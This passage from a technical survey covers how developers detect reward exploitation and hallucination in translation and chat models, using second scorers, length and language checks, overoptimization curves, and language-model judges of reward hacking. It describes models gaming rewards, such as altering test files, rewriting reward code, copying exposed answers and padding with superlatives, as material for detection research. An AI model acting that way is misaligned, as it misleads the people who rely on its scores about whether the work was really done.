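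A phrase may become more frequent because it is useful, so a rise alone is not evidence of exploitation. Deleting the phrase from a sample of responses and scoring them again helps to show whether the reward overvalues it. It does if the reward falls but readers find the responses no worse. Some fixed responses, such as a standard refusal or the answer "yes", are appropriate, and for these the test is whether they suit their prompts.

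Similar responses to one prompt are weaker evidence of reward exploitation than repetition across unrelated prompts, because a model that has learned the right answer will also repeat it. Only repetition across unrelated prompts corresponds to the universal translation. Huang and colleagues note that responses to the same prompt grow more alike late in training, and that the reward model then gives them nearly identical scores.

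#### Length

No fixed length range suits all open questions, because "What is the capital of Peru?" needs one word, while a request for a business plan may need several pages. The ratio of the trained model's response length to the starting model's shows whether training has made the model wordier, but not whether the extra words help the user.

Evaluations of chat models correct for response length. AlpacaEval 2, a common test, has a language model choose between two responses and also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length. A method from Huang and colleagues that keeps updating the reward model during training raised the win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% over ordinary training with the same algorithm, but raised the length-controlled rate by only 2.9% to 6.1%. Length probably accounts for part of the larger gain, but not all of it, since some improvement remains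 after the adjustment.

#### Language mixing

Language identification transfers best, because users generally expect a reply in the language of their prompt. The exceptions are requests for translation, language lessons, quotations and program code. Language identification is still weak on short text, mixed-language text and small languages.

Language mixing can also occur without a learned score overrating the mixed text. In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format of the output, but not the language of the reasoning. The model's reasoning often mixed languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language to the training of the next model, R1, performance fell slightly. Mixing may therefore have helped the model reach correct answers, or at least did not hinder it.

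In Liu and colleagues' translation runs, by contrast, the QE model itself gave high scores to text in the wrong language. A developer can tell these two cases apart by scoring the same response in the requested language and in a mix of languages. A higher score for the mixed version points to a fault in a learned reward. If a rule gives both versions the same score, the developer has left the language requirement out of the reward.

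#### Coverage

Outside translation, word alignment works only for tasks that supply a source text. In a summary, low recall is normal because the writer is supposed to leave things out, but a sentence with no counterpart in the source may be invented. Precision is therefore the useful part of the score, although it also penalizes summaries that reword the source heavily. For a request such as "suggest a name for my bakery", there is nothing to align. A response that ignored the request entirely could pass every check in this section if it was fluent, normal in length and different from the model's other responses.

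## Scoring the output with a second model

A detached output such as the hotel sentence about Stockholm can pass every check on the text alone except word alignment. A second model can compare the meaning of the whole output with the source or with a human translation of it. Developers can choose from four kinds of scorer.

| Scorer | What it compares | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference metric, such as COMET | The output with a human translation | A human translation of every source sentence | High for new text, because translators must write the references |
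| QE model, such as COMET-Kiwi | The output with the source | Only the two texts | One run of the scoring model per output |
| Sentence similarity, such as LaBSE | A vector for the source with a vector for the output | An encoder that covers both languages | Low, since the source vector can be reused for every model under test |
| Language model as judge | The output with the source, under written instructions | A prompt and a model that is good at both languages | Usually the highest per output of the three that need no reference |

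Reference metrics are practical only on a fixed test set, because live traffic comes without human translations. A test set is enough to compare a trained model with its starting model, but not to stop a bad output before a user sees it.

### Measuring how well a scorer ranks outputs

These scorers return a number, and a developer has to choose the threshold at which the number raises an alarm. To compare scorers without choosing one, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a random failure looks more suspicious than a random sound output:

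$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{fail}}>s_{\text{sound}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{fail}}=s_{\text{sound}})$$

where $s$ is the suspicion score. Suppose three failures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four sound outputs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the 12 possible pairs, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Random scores give 0.5.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so a scorer with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Some studies therefore also report precision at a fixed recall.

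### Quality estimation and detached output

In 2022, Guerreiro and colleagues tested whether COMET-QE, one of the best reference-free quality estimation models of the time, could detect hallucinations. Most of the translations it flagged were wrong, and it did about as well on ordinary errors as COMET, which also had the reference translation. But although hallucinations are very bad translations, COMET-QE found fewer than half as many of them as COMET did, and it missed almost all the fully detached ones. It matched COMET only on oscillatory hallucinations.

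These misses matter most when a developer uses QE as a filter, ignoring flagged outputs unless their quality scores are also low, as in the repeated-output check. Guerreiro and colleagues tried the same filter on outputs flagged by sequence log-probability, the average log-probability that the translation model gives its own tokens. The COMET-QE filter discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations that sequence log-probability had correctly flagged.

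*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) compared more scorers on the same annotated translations. The table gives each scorer's AUROC as a percentage and its precision at the threshold that catches 90% of the hallucinations.

| Scorer | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision | AUROC, fully detached | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (with reference) | 75.4 | 14.4 | 89.6 | 16.6 |
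| COMET (with reference) | 83.4 | 19.2 | 87.7 | 12.6 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |
| Sequence log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| LASER similarity | 79.4 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 20.8 |
| LaBSE similarity | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| XNLI (mutual entailment) | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |

COMET-QE's precision of 6.0% for fully detached output is only slightly better than the roughly 3.5% that flagging every translation in the set would give. LaBSE beats both reference metrics on every measure, even though it doesn't use a human translation. Fixed cut-offs for reference metrics can also fail in a new setting. Earlier studies treated a chrF score below 1% as the sign of a hallucination, but only 2 of the 1.3 million translations in Guerreiro and colleagues' data scored that low.

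The usual explanation for COMET-QE's failure is that its training data contained few very bad translations. *Penalizing Length* cites earlier work for a second explanation, that QE models tend to rely more on the output's fluency than on its faithfulness to the source. A fluent hallucination such as "The staff were very friendly and helpful" can therefore score well.

COMET-QE was much better at picking the best of several translations. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 flagged translations, generated ten alternatives for each, and kept the alternative with the highest COMET-QE score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to a third of its earlier level. Selecting by COMET-QE also worked better than selecting by sequence log-probability. Most of the alternatives were probably real attempts at translation, which QE models are trained to rank.

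### Sentence similarity

LaBSE turns a sentence in any of its languages into a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the source vector $u$ and the output vector $v$:

$$\text{sim}(x,y)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

LaBSE's developers trained it to pick out a sentence's translation from among other sentences. The wrong answers in its training were therefore often fluent but unrelated sentences, which are rare in the data used to train quality estimation (QE) models. Dale and colleagues found that LaBSE was the only scorer that clearly separated full hallucinations, partial hallucinations and other translations. LASER also compares vectors, but it was not trained to rank translations, and its scores for the three groups overlapped heavily.

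XNLI comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its score is the probability that the output follows from the source, multiplied by the probability that the source follows from the output. For example, if a translation leaves out half of its source, the first probability might be 0.95 but the second only 0.1, so the score would be about 0.1. This explains why XNLI also flagged many incomplete translations. Most of its scores lie near 0 or 1, so they are little help in judging how severe an error is.

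LaBSE does not measure overall translation quality. It missed most ordinary translation errors, and its scores can be misleading for short texts. The examples below come from *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of annotated translations.

| English source | Spanish output | Annotators' judgement | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A time stamp, "Z, 2010-11-0104:56" | A sentence about a draft law on social security | Hallucination | 0.09 |
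| ":::Jeez." | "Dios mío." | Correct | 0.48 |
| "Bye," | "Hasta luego, amigo." | Hallucination ("amigo" is added) | 0.63 |
| "Kemet." | "Kemet." | Correct | 1.00 |

The correct translation of "Jeez" scores below the one with an invented friend, so no threshold could accept the first and reject the second. The exact copy in the last row is correct because Kemet is a name, but any other exact copy of a source would also score 1.00. A good translation into the wrong language should score well too, because LaBSE places sentences with the same meaning close together whatever their language. Similarity scoring therefore needs a language check first, as word alignment does.

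#### Results in more languages

The HalOmi dataset shows how far the German-English results generalise. Dale and colleagues used the smallest NLLB-200 model, with 600 million parameters, to translate in 18 directions. Professional translators marked each output as having no hallucination, one or two invented words, a partial hallucination or a full one, and graded omissions the same way. According to *OTTAWA* (2024), a study of word alignment for detecting such errors, the dataset has 2,865 examples. Because the labels have several levels of severity, scorers are measured by the share of differently labelled pairs they put in the right order, which is the counterpart of AUROC. The next table gives averages for hallucinations and omissions together.

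| Scorer | Five languages with much text, to and from English | Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, to and from English |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| COMET-QE | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| XNLI | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| LASER | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| LaBSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 0.85 | 0.79 |

XNLI, which nearly matched LaBSE on German to English, was close to chance for the three languages with little text. LaBSE's results varied widely, from 0.82 for English to Yoruba down to 0.57 for Kashmiri to English. Dale and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training data, since a scorer can't compare meanings in a language it was hardly trained on. Sequence log-probability needs no second model and was almost as good for these languages as for the others. For Manipuri to English it scored 0.81, compared with 0.60 for LaBSE.

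The annotators discarded garbled output and text in the wrong language, so these figures say nothing about copying or off-target output.

### Newer QE models and language-model judges

BLASER 2.0-QE, the best scorer in the table, is also a QE model. Its developers started with multilingual sentence vectors and tuned the model to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning. A scorer without a reference translation therefore does not have to fail on detached output. COMET-QE also did better on HalOmi than on the German-English data. For hallucinations alone, it averaged 0.75, compared with 0.78 for LaBSE and 0.79 for sequence log-probability. The reason for the improvement is unclear because the two datasets used different translation models, languages and definitions of a hallucination.

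It is unclear whether the QE models of 2025 and 2026 still miss fully detached output. The evidence from Liu and colleagues' 2026 training runs is not reassuring, because MetricX gave a high score to an output that never mentioned the subject of its source. But training had selected that output for its high score, so the example doesn't show how often MetricX overrates hallucinations that arise by accident.

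A developer can test a QE model on the two annotated datasets before relying on it. A quicker test is to pair each source with the translation of a different source and check that the scores fall sharply. A QE model that fails this test is useless for finding detached output, but passing it is weaker evidence, because artificial failures differ from natural ones. Dale and colleagues also produced artificial hallucinations by weakening the connection between NLLB's encoder and decoder. On these, LaBSE's score rose from 0.78 to 0.82, while sequence log-probability's score fell from 0.79 to 0.72.

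A language model acting as judge is more flexible, because its instructions can name the requested language and describe each kind of failure. Wu and colleagues used one to count unfaithful translations. But a judge that agrees well with human ratings of ordinary translations may still miss hallucinations. COMET-QE also did well on ordinary errors, so the judge needs the same tests on annotated hallucinations.

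#### Errors caused by length

Both QE models and judges make errors that depend on length. *Penalizing Length* measures these errors in two experiments. The first lengthened professional translations from one segment to five by adding the next part of the same document. Every passage was free of errors, so the scores should have stayed level, but all six scorers gave lower scores to the longer passages in every language pair. On a scale that deducts 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one, MetricX-24 QE fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points and COMET-Kiwi by 1.5 to 5.6. The four judges, which listed the errors they found and graded their severity, fell by 1.7 to 13.5 points.

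The second experiment used 1,759 pairs of translations. Both translations in a pair had the same source, but one was longer. Two professional annotators had judged the translations in each pair equal in quality, so an unbiased scorer would favour the shorter version half the time.

| Scorer | Shorter version favoured, from English | Shorter version favoured, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
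| COMET-Kiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Judge based on Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

If training makes a model's translations wordier, their COMET-Kiwi scores may fall and their scores from a Gemini judge may rise, even when readers would see no difference in quality. Comparing translations from before and after training within groups of similar length removes much of this problem.

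The study traces the first error in MetricX to its training data, which contained few error-free long translations. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased. Training the model to predict errors per unit of length rather than total errors reduced the bias substantially.

#### Errors caused by small changes in wording

A second scorer can also penalize harmless changes too heavily. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, searched automatically for small changes to German-English translations that caused large drops in BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET. In one example, changing "just a large pot" to "just a large casserole" lowered COMET by 2.4 standard deviations and human ratings by about 1.0. The metrics fell significantly more than human ratings in 25 of 36 combinations of metric, test year and search method.

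The search kept only changes that the metrics penalized heavily, so these results exaggerate the typical error. But such cases are easy to find, and one search method succeeded on more than 98% of translations for BLEURT. A drop in the second model's score after training may therefore reflect new wording, and people should read some of the affected outputs before blaming the reward.

### Why the second scorer must be independent of the reward

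A second scorer can expose a faulty reward only if it doesn't share the fault. Write the reward as $r=q+e_r$ and the second score as $s=q+e_s$, where $q$ is true quality and the other terms are errors. Two accurate scorers will always correlate, because both contain $q$. What matters is the correlation $\rho$ between their errors. If the errors have the same spread and are linearly related, an output that the reward overrates by $e_r$ is overrated by the second scorer by $\rho e_r$ on average, which leaves a gap of

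$$r-s=(1-\rho)\,e_r$$

With $\rho=0$, a reward error of 10 points is visible in full. With $\rho=0.8$, only 2 points of it remain visible.

In Yan and colleagues' training runs, the metrics that tended to move together shared a language model. BERTScore and BLEURT both use BERT, and COMET and UniTE both use XLM-RoBERTa. For translation out of English, BERTScore and BLEURT correlated at 0.82, even though these runs included BLEURT's collapses. But in the English-German collapse, BERTScore turned negative while BLEURT rose, so BERTScore would have exposed the problem. A high correlation across all runs therefore doesn't show whether one metric will catch a particular exploit of the other.

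A second model can be misleading if it is closely related to the one used in training. UniTE can score an output against the reference translation alone, or against the reference and the source. In another of their runs, training an English-German model on the second version raised that version's score by 21.72% and the first version's by 21.99%, while COMET fell by 4.28% and BLEU by 39.08%. A developer who checked one version of UniTE only with the other would have missed the problem.

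#### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for any case in which the same or a related metric both shapes a system's output and evaluates it. This includes choosing training data with a metric, as well as training against it. In their main experiment they left the translation model unchanged and used a metric to choose among its outputs. For each source, the model generated a set $C$ of 20 candidates, and the method chose the one most similar on average to all of them according to the metric $M$:

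$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y\in C}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y'\in C}M(y,y')$$

This is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The table shows the English-Chinese results. The greedy baseline takes the most probable next token at every step and uses no metric. MetricX here gives an error score, so lower is better.

| Selection | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMET-Kiwi | MetricX QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no metric | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.34 |
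| By COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.17 |
| By BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.18 |

Checking the COMET-selected translations with COMET-Kiwi or MetricX would have shown an improvement, but the word- and character-based scores fell, and even BLEURT dipped slightly. The disagreement came from a minority of outputs, since COMET and chrF still agreed on whether the translation had improved or worsened in about 63% of cases.

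Human ratings confirmed that selection had inflated COMET scores. In the 2024 WMT evaluation, Tower-v2, which used COMET to choose its outputs, ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics but not in human ratings. Pombal and colleagues also found that selecting by BLEURT inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting by COMET did. The correlation between BLEURT and COMET scores for individual translations was 0.75.

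Language-model judges showed the same problem. For Chinese to English, selecting translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised that judge's average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, also rated the selected translations slightly higher than the greedy ones, so agreement between two judges doesn't rule out the problem either.

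Replacing COMET with another single metric did not solve the problem in the WMT data. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely each metric's comparisons between Tower-v2 and other strong systems matched those of human judges, where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.678, MetricX 0.652, COMET-Kiwi 0.648, and chrF, the most independent of the four, scored 0.456.

Their correction, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, using translations that COMET did not help to select. It then predicts the scores COMET should give the suspect translations. MintAdjust raised agreement on the strong systems to 0.685, but when they included weaker systems, its agreement was practically the same as COMET's (0.828 for both).

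A developer should therefore choose a second scorer that differs from the reward in its underlying language model, training data and inputs, and add a word-based metric where reference translations exist. Bilingual readers can then check the outputs on which the scores disagree most. The developer must also avoid using the second scorer during development, because repeatedly using it to choose the best version of the model makes it an interfering metric too.

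### The gap between reward and held-out score in general models

Reference metrics and sentence similarity have limited use for chat, because many prompts have no single correct answer and a good answer doesn't have the same meaning as the question. Entailment can still help with summaries if the developer tests only whether the summary follows from the source. For most prompts, the closest equivalent of a second QE model is a second reward model that wasn't used in training.

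*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the classic experiment on this gap. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human raters, so the researchers could measure true quality exactly. They trained other reward models as imperfect proxies for it and then optimised a language model against each proxy. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. When the researchers picked the best of several samples by the proxy's score, the gold score followed

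$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The gold score rises, peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and then declines. The proxy score fits a similar curve with a much smaller $\beta$, so it rises for longer. The next table shows the effect with invented values, using $\alpha=1$ for both scores and $\beta=0.1$ for the gold score but 0.01 for the proxy.

| Distance $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
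| 2 | 1.96 | 1.60 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 4.75 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 7.36 | 1.60 | 5.76 |

The gap is already present at $d=2$, while the gold score is still improving. A growing gap is therefore an early warning, and overoptimisation begins only when the gold score starts to fall, here after $d=5$. In the experiments, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the researchers could predict how high the gold score would peak.

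A later study from 2024, cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), found the same rise and fall in direct policy optimisation, which trains a language model directly on people's choices between responses, without a separate reward model. Training this way therefore still requires a held-out score.

Real developers have no gold model, and their held-out scorer has errors of its own. To put the two scores on one scale, they can divide each change by the score's standard deviation on the starting model's outputs:

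$$G_t=\frac{\bar r_t-\bar r_0}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\bar s_t-\bar s_0}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar r_t$ and $\bar s_t$ are the average reward and held-out score after $t$ training steps. A rising $G_t$ is a reason to read outputs. A fall in $\bar s_t$ while $\bar r_t$ rises is stronger evidence, but it may still be an error of the second scorer. If the two scorers share a fault, neither signal may appear. In He and colleagues' Czech-Ukrainian run, for instance, COMET rose along with a related QE reward while BLEURT fell.

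### Language models as detectors of reward hacking

A judge can also look directly for signs of exploitation. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 entries for such detectors. It defines reward hacking broadly, as satisfying an evaluation signal without doing the intended task, whether or not any training took place.

Their main test used 5,021 cases from six of the datasets. Each case was a prompt and one response, which could be a long session of tool use. A language model read each case, without being told its source, and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it showed reward hacking. The last two columns of the table give accuracy with the threshold at 50. Only MALT and TRACE consist of tool-use sessions with many turns.

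| Judge | AUROC, all cases pooled | False-positive rate | Accuracy, other datasets | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (not run on MALT) | 0.960 | 9.4% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 88.3% | 76.2% |
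| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 73.6% | 83.0% |

Pooling datasets can inflate a judge's AUROC, because the score then also reflects comparisons between obvious hacks from one dataset and obviously clean responses from another. When Quan and colleagues calculated AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results, Qwen's fell from 0.962 to 0.943 and Gemini's from 0.960 to 0.951.

For the four strongest judges with complete results, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on the tool-use sessions. Their recall fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points, so they missed a much larger share of the hacks. Session length may be one reason, but the tool-use datasets also differ from the others in their tasks, kinds of hacking and how people labelled them. GPT-5 Nano made the opposite error, flagging more than a third of all clean responses.

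The judges' accuracy also varied by type of hack. The same four judges classified at least 98% of cases correctly when the hack rewrote the code that computes the reward, but only 54% to 72% when it interfered with the test environment, though that group had at most 43 cases.

Changing the judge's input had mixed effects. Removing the tested model's reasoning from the text raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 for a Qwen judge with 4 billion parameters, but lowered it from 0.977 to 0.950 for Qwen 3.5 Flash on 800 cases. When Qwen 3.5 Flash first extracted the suspicious passages and then judged only those, its AUROC was 0.958. When GPT-5 Nano chose the passages instead, AUROC fell to 0.879.

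Training a judge on known hacks did not reliably help it detect new ones. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on five of the datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but AUROC on one dataset fell by 0.140. Training on the open-ended cases also lowered AUROC on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445, which is worse than chance.

#### How much of the benchmark concerns learned rewards

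The way the 5,021 cases arose limits what they show about models tuned against learned rewards.

| Dataset | Cases | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | GPT-4o answered tasks whose prompts stated a flawed scoring rule |
| Jozdien's realistic reward hacks | 1,605 | Claude Sonnet 4 wrote prompted hacks and sound answers to coding and literary questions |
| TRACE | 517 | Claude Opus 4.5 produced coding sessions with simulated tools |
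| MALT | 419 | Various agents worked on software and research tasks, some under instructions to misbehave |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | o4-mini solved arithmetic puzzles or altered the test file |
| Matonski's prompts | 100 | GPT-OSS-20B did a calculation or copied the answer from an exposed file |

Quan and colleagues do not describe any of these six datasets as the product of training against a learned reward. Four of them, with 85% of the cases, contain hacks that researchers deliberately elicited. The closest match to hacks from such training is the group of 2,261 style cases, which includes clean responses for comparison. In one example, the model writes a recommendation letter that is scored partly on its number of positive words, so it adds superlatives. The four strongest judges with complete results classified 91% to 95% of the style cases correctly. Sycophancy, which learned rewards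 can encourage when raters favour agreement over accuracy, appears only in the multiple-choice part of the benchmark.

In School of Reward Hacks, the judge can also read in the prompt how the response will be scored. When the reward is learned, the text contains no such description. A judge could still recognise a hotel review as a bad translation of a news report, because it can compare the translation with the source. But if a reward model overrates confident openings or long lists, a single response that contains them may look ordinary. To learn whether training made such features more common, the developer still has to ask the judge to compare responses from the model before and after training, without saying which is which.

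## Using the model's own confidence and disagreement between samples

A translation model computes a probability for each token it outputs, and a developer who runs the model can read these probabilities without a reference translation or a second model. In ordinary models, low probabilities are a useful sign of hallucination. Training against a reward changes the probabilities, which can make them useless for detecting hallucinations.

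### Sequence log-probability

Sequence log-probability is the average log-probability of an output's tokens. For an output $y$ of $L$ tokens,

$$\ell_\theta(y;x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log P(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k};\theta)$$

The value is zero if every token has a probability of 1, and it falls as the tokens become less likely. The table shows this value for a correct translation of "Vielen Dank" and for the hotel sentence that Guerreiro and colleagues' model produced in place of a phrase about mobile phones. The calculations use natural logarithms and invented token probabilities.

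| Output | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Sequence log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you very much." | 0.85, 0.98, 0.60, 0.97, 0.95 | −0.78 | −0.16 |
| "The staff were very friendly and helpful." | 0.15, 0.02, 0.80, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | −7.16 | −0.90 |

The first two tokens account for about four fifths of the hallucination's total. Nothing in the German supports "The staff", but the rest of the sentence is easy to predict from that opening. A longer hallucination of the same kind would therefore have a better average. Dividing by length is still necessary, because a good 50-token translation with the same average as "Thank you very much" has a sum of −7.8, which is lower than the hotel sentence's.

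Guerreiro and colleagues compared hallucination detectors in 2022. Sequence log-probability was the best of those that needed no reference translation, and it did about as well as COMET, which needs one. It was better than COMET at detecting strongly detached output, but COMET and COMET-QE were both better at detecting oscillatory output. The researchers therefore suggest combining the alarms from sequence log-probability and COMET-QE.

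Their explanation is that a model is unsure when it hallucinates. Each token's probability depends on the source, which gives little support to a detached output. The model's confidence also ranked well partly because COMET-QE and the simple text checks were weak detectors. Dale and colleagues later tested LaBSE on the same translations, and it did better.

Low confidence can also have harmless causes. A model has to divide its probability among equally good translations, so a sound translation of a free or idiomatic passage may receive a low score. The score also doesn't give the probability that an output is correct. If a model were well calibrated, 80% of its outputs with 80% confidence would be correct, but Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier work that found NMT models poorly calibrated. Sequence log-probability can still rank outputs without good calibration, as long as failures tend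 to score lower than sound translations.

### Disagreement between samples

Dropout switches off a random part of a neural network at each training step, which keeps the model from relying too heavily on any few units. If the developer leaves it on during translation, the model produces slightly different translations of the same source. Guerreiro and colleagues generated $N=10$ of these for each source and measured how well they agreed with the original output $y$:

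$$\text{agreement}(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SIM}(h_i,y)$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th dropout translation and SIM is METEOR, a score based on matching words. Low agreement is the warning sign.

For a German sentence about a van with a shower and toilet, the model's original output was "The staff were very friendly and helpful. The room was clean and comfortable." A dropout translation began "In our 2 person van with shower/WC there was enough room". The two share only the words "room" and "was", so this sample would lower the average sharply.

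Disagreement between samples detected a good proportion of the hallucinations, though fewer than sequence log-probability did, and it requires ten extra translations per source. It was much better at detecting hallucinations than less serious errors. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that most hallucinations are unstable, meaning that a small change in the network is often enough to produce a sound translation. The failure therefore owes more to chance than to a lasting defect.

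The exception was fully detached hallucinations, which were the hardest to correct when the researchers replaced flagged outputs with dropout translations, probably because the training data contains close copies of these hallucinations. Some do disappear, as the van example shows. But if all ten samples contain the same stock sentence, they agree with the original translation, and the detector doesn't flag it.

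#### Factual errors in language models

Researchers use the same idea to find factual errors in general language models. They usually draw the samples at random because people who use a model through a company's interface cannot turn on dropout. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning, then calculates entropy from each group's share of the answers, using the formula that Yan and colleagues applied to repeated translations. SelfCheckGPT compares a response with other samples and looks for statements that those samples do not support. Both methods find invented facts that change from one sample to the next, but they cannot find a mistake that the model repeats every time. If all the answers fall into one group, for example, the semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

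Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often tuned models repeat themselves in this way, using ten sampled answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. When Liu grouped the answers by shared word pairs, all ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions. With grouping by sentence vectors, this rose to 79%. On the 40% identified by word pairs, sample disagreement had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each next token, had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions and 0.724 on grade-school mathematics.

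Tuning caused much of this repetition, but the amount varied with the method. For Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with a single group rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the tuned one. In the Zephyr models, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4.0% after direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's choices between responses. For Tülu 3, the share was only 0.5%.

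Liu tested factual questions and mathematics, not outputs that exploit a reward, so the claim that sample disagreement would also miss exploitation is an inference. The inference is strong when training has led the model to give the same bad output in nearly every sample.

### Why confidence can fail after reward training

The objective that combines a reward with a drift penalty has an exact solution. For each source $x$, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the optimal model as

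$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective for a single source:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

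The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the trained model. The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when $\pi_\theta=\pi^{*}$, so the objective is highest there.

In logarithms, the solution reads

$$\log\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

The trained model's confidence in an output is therefore the starting model's confidence plus the scaled reward, minus a constant for that source sentence. If the reward overrates a hallucination, training adds that error to the confidence the detector uses.

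For two outputs of the same source, $Z(x)$ cancels and leaves the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_{\text{good}}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{good}}\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{bad}}-r_{\text{good}}}{\beta}\right)$$

For example, the correct translation of the whisky heading received a reward of 2.84, while the version with five invented rules received 5.60. If the starting model's odds are 100 to 1 against the invented version and $\beta=0.5$, the reward difference of 2.76 multiplies the odds of the invented version by $\exp(2.76/0.5)$, or about 250, making them about 2.5 to 1 in its favour. The rewards come from He and colleagues' run, which used a different algorithm (repeated best-of-eight selection), so this calculation illustrates the formula and does not reconstruct their training.

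The result depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the odds | Odds of the invented version to the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 to 25 |
| 1 | 16 | 1 to 6 |
| 0.6 | 99 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 9,900 | 99 to 1 |

A developer cannot copy a safe value of $\beta$ from another project, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because the odds formula uses only the differences between rewards. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of human-feedback training that people's comparisons of responses also reveal only these differences.

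A reward can cause this reversal even if it is informative about the starting model's usual outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, with starting probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Across the starting model's outputs, the reward correlates positively with true acceptability. But the rare third output has the highest reward because of a feature unrelated to quality, so optimisation moves probability to it.

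The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real runs may not reach. It also implies that errors become hard to detect from confidence only when the reward overrates them. If the reward correctly gives a hallucination a low score, training makes it less probable, and sequence log-probability may detect it more easily than before.

#### Calibration when the reward is accurate

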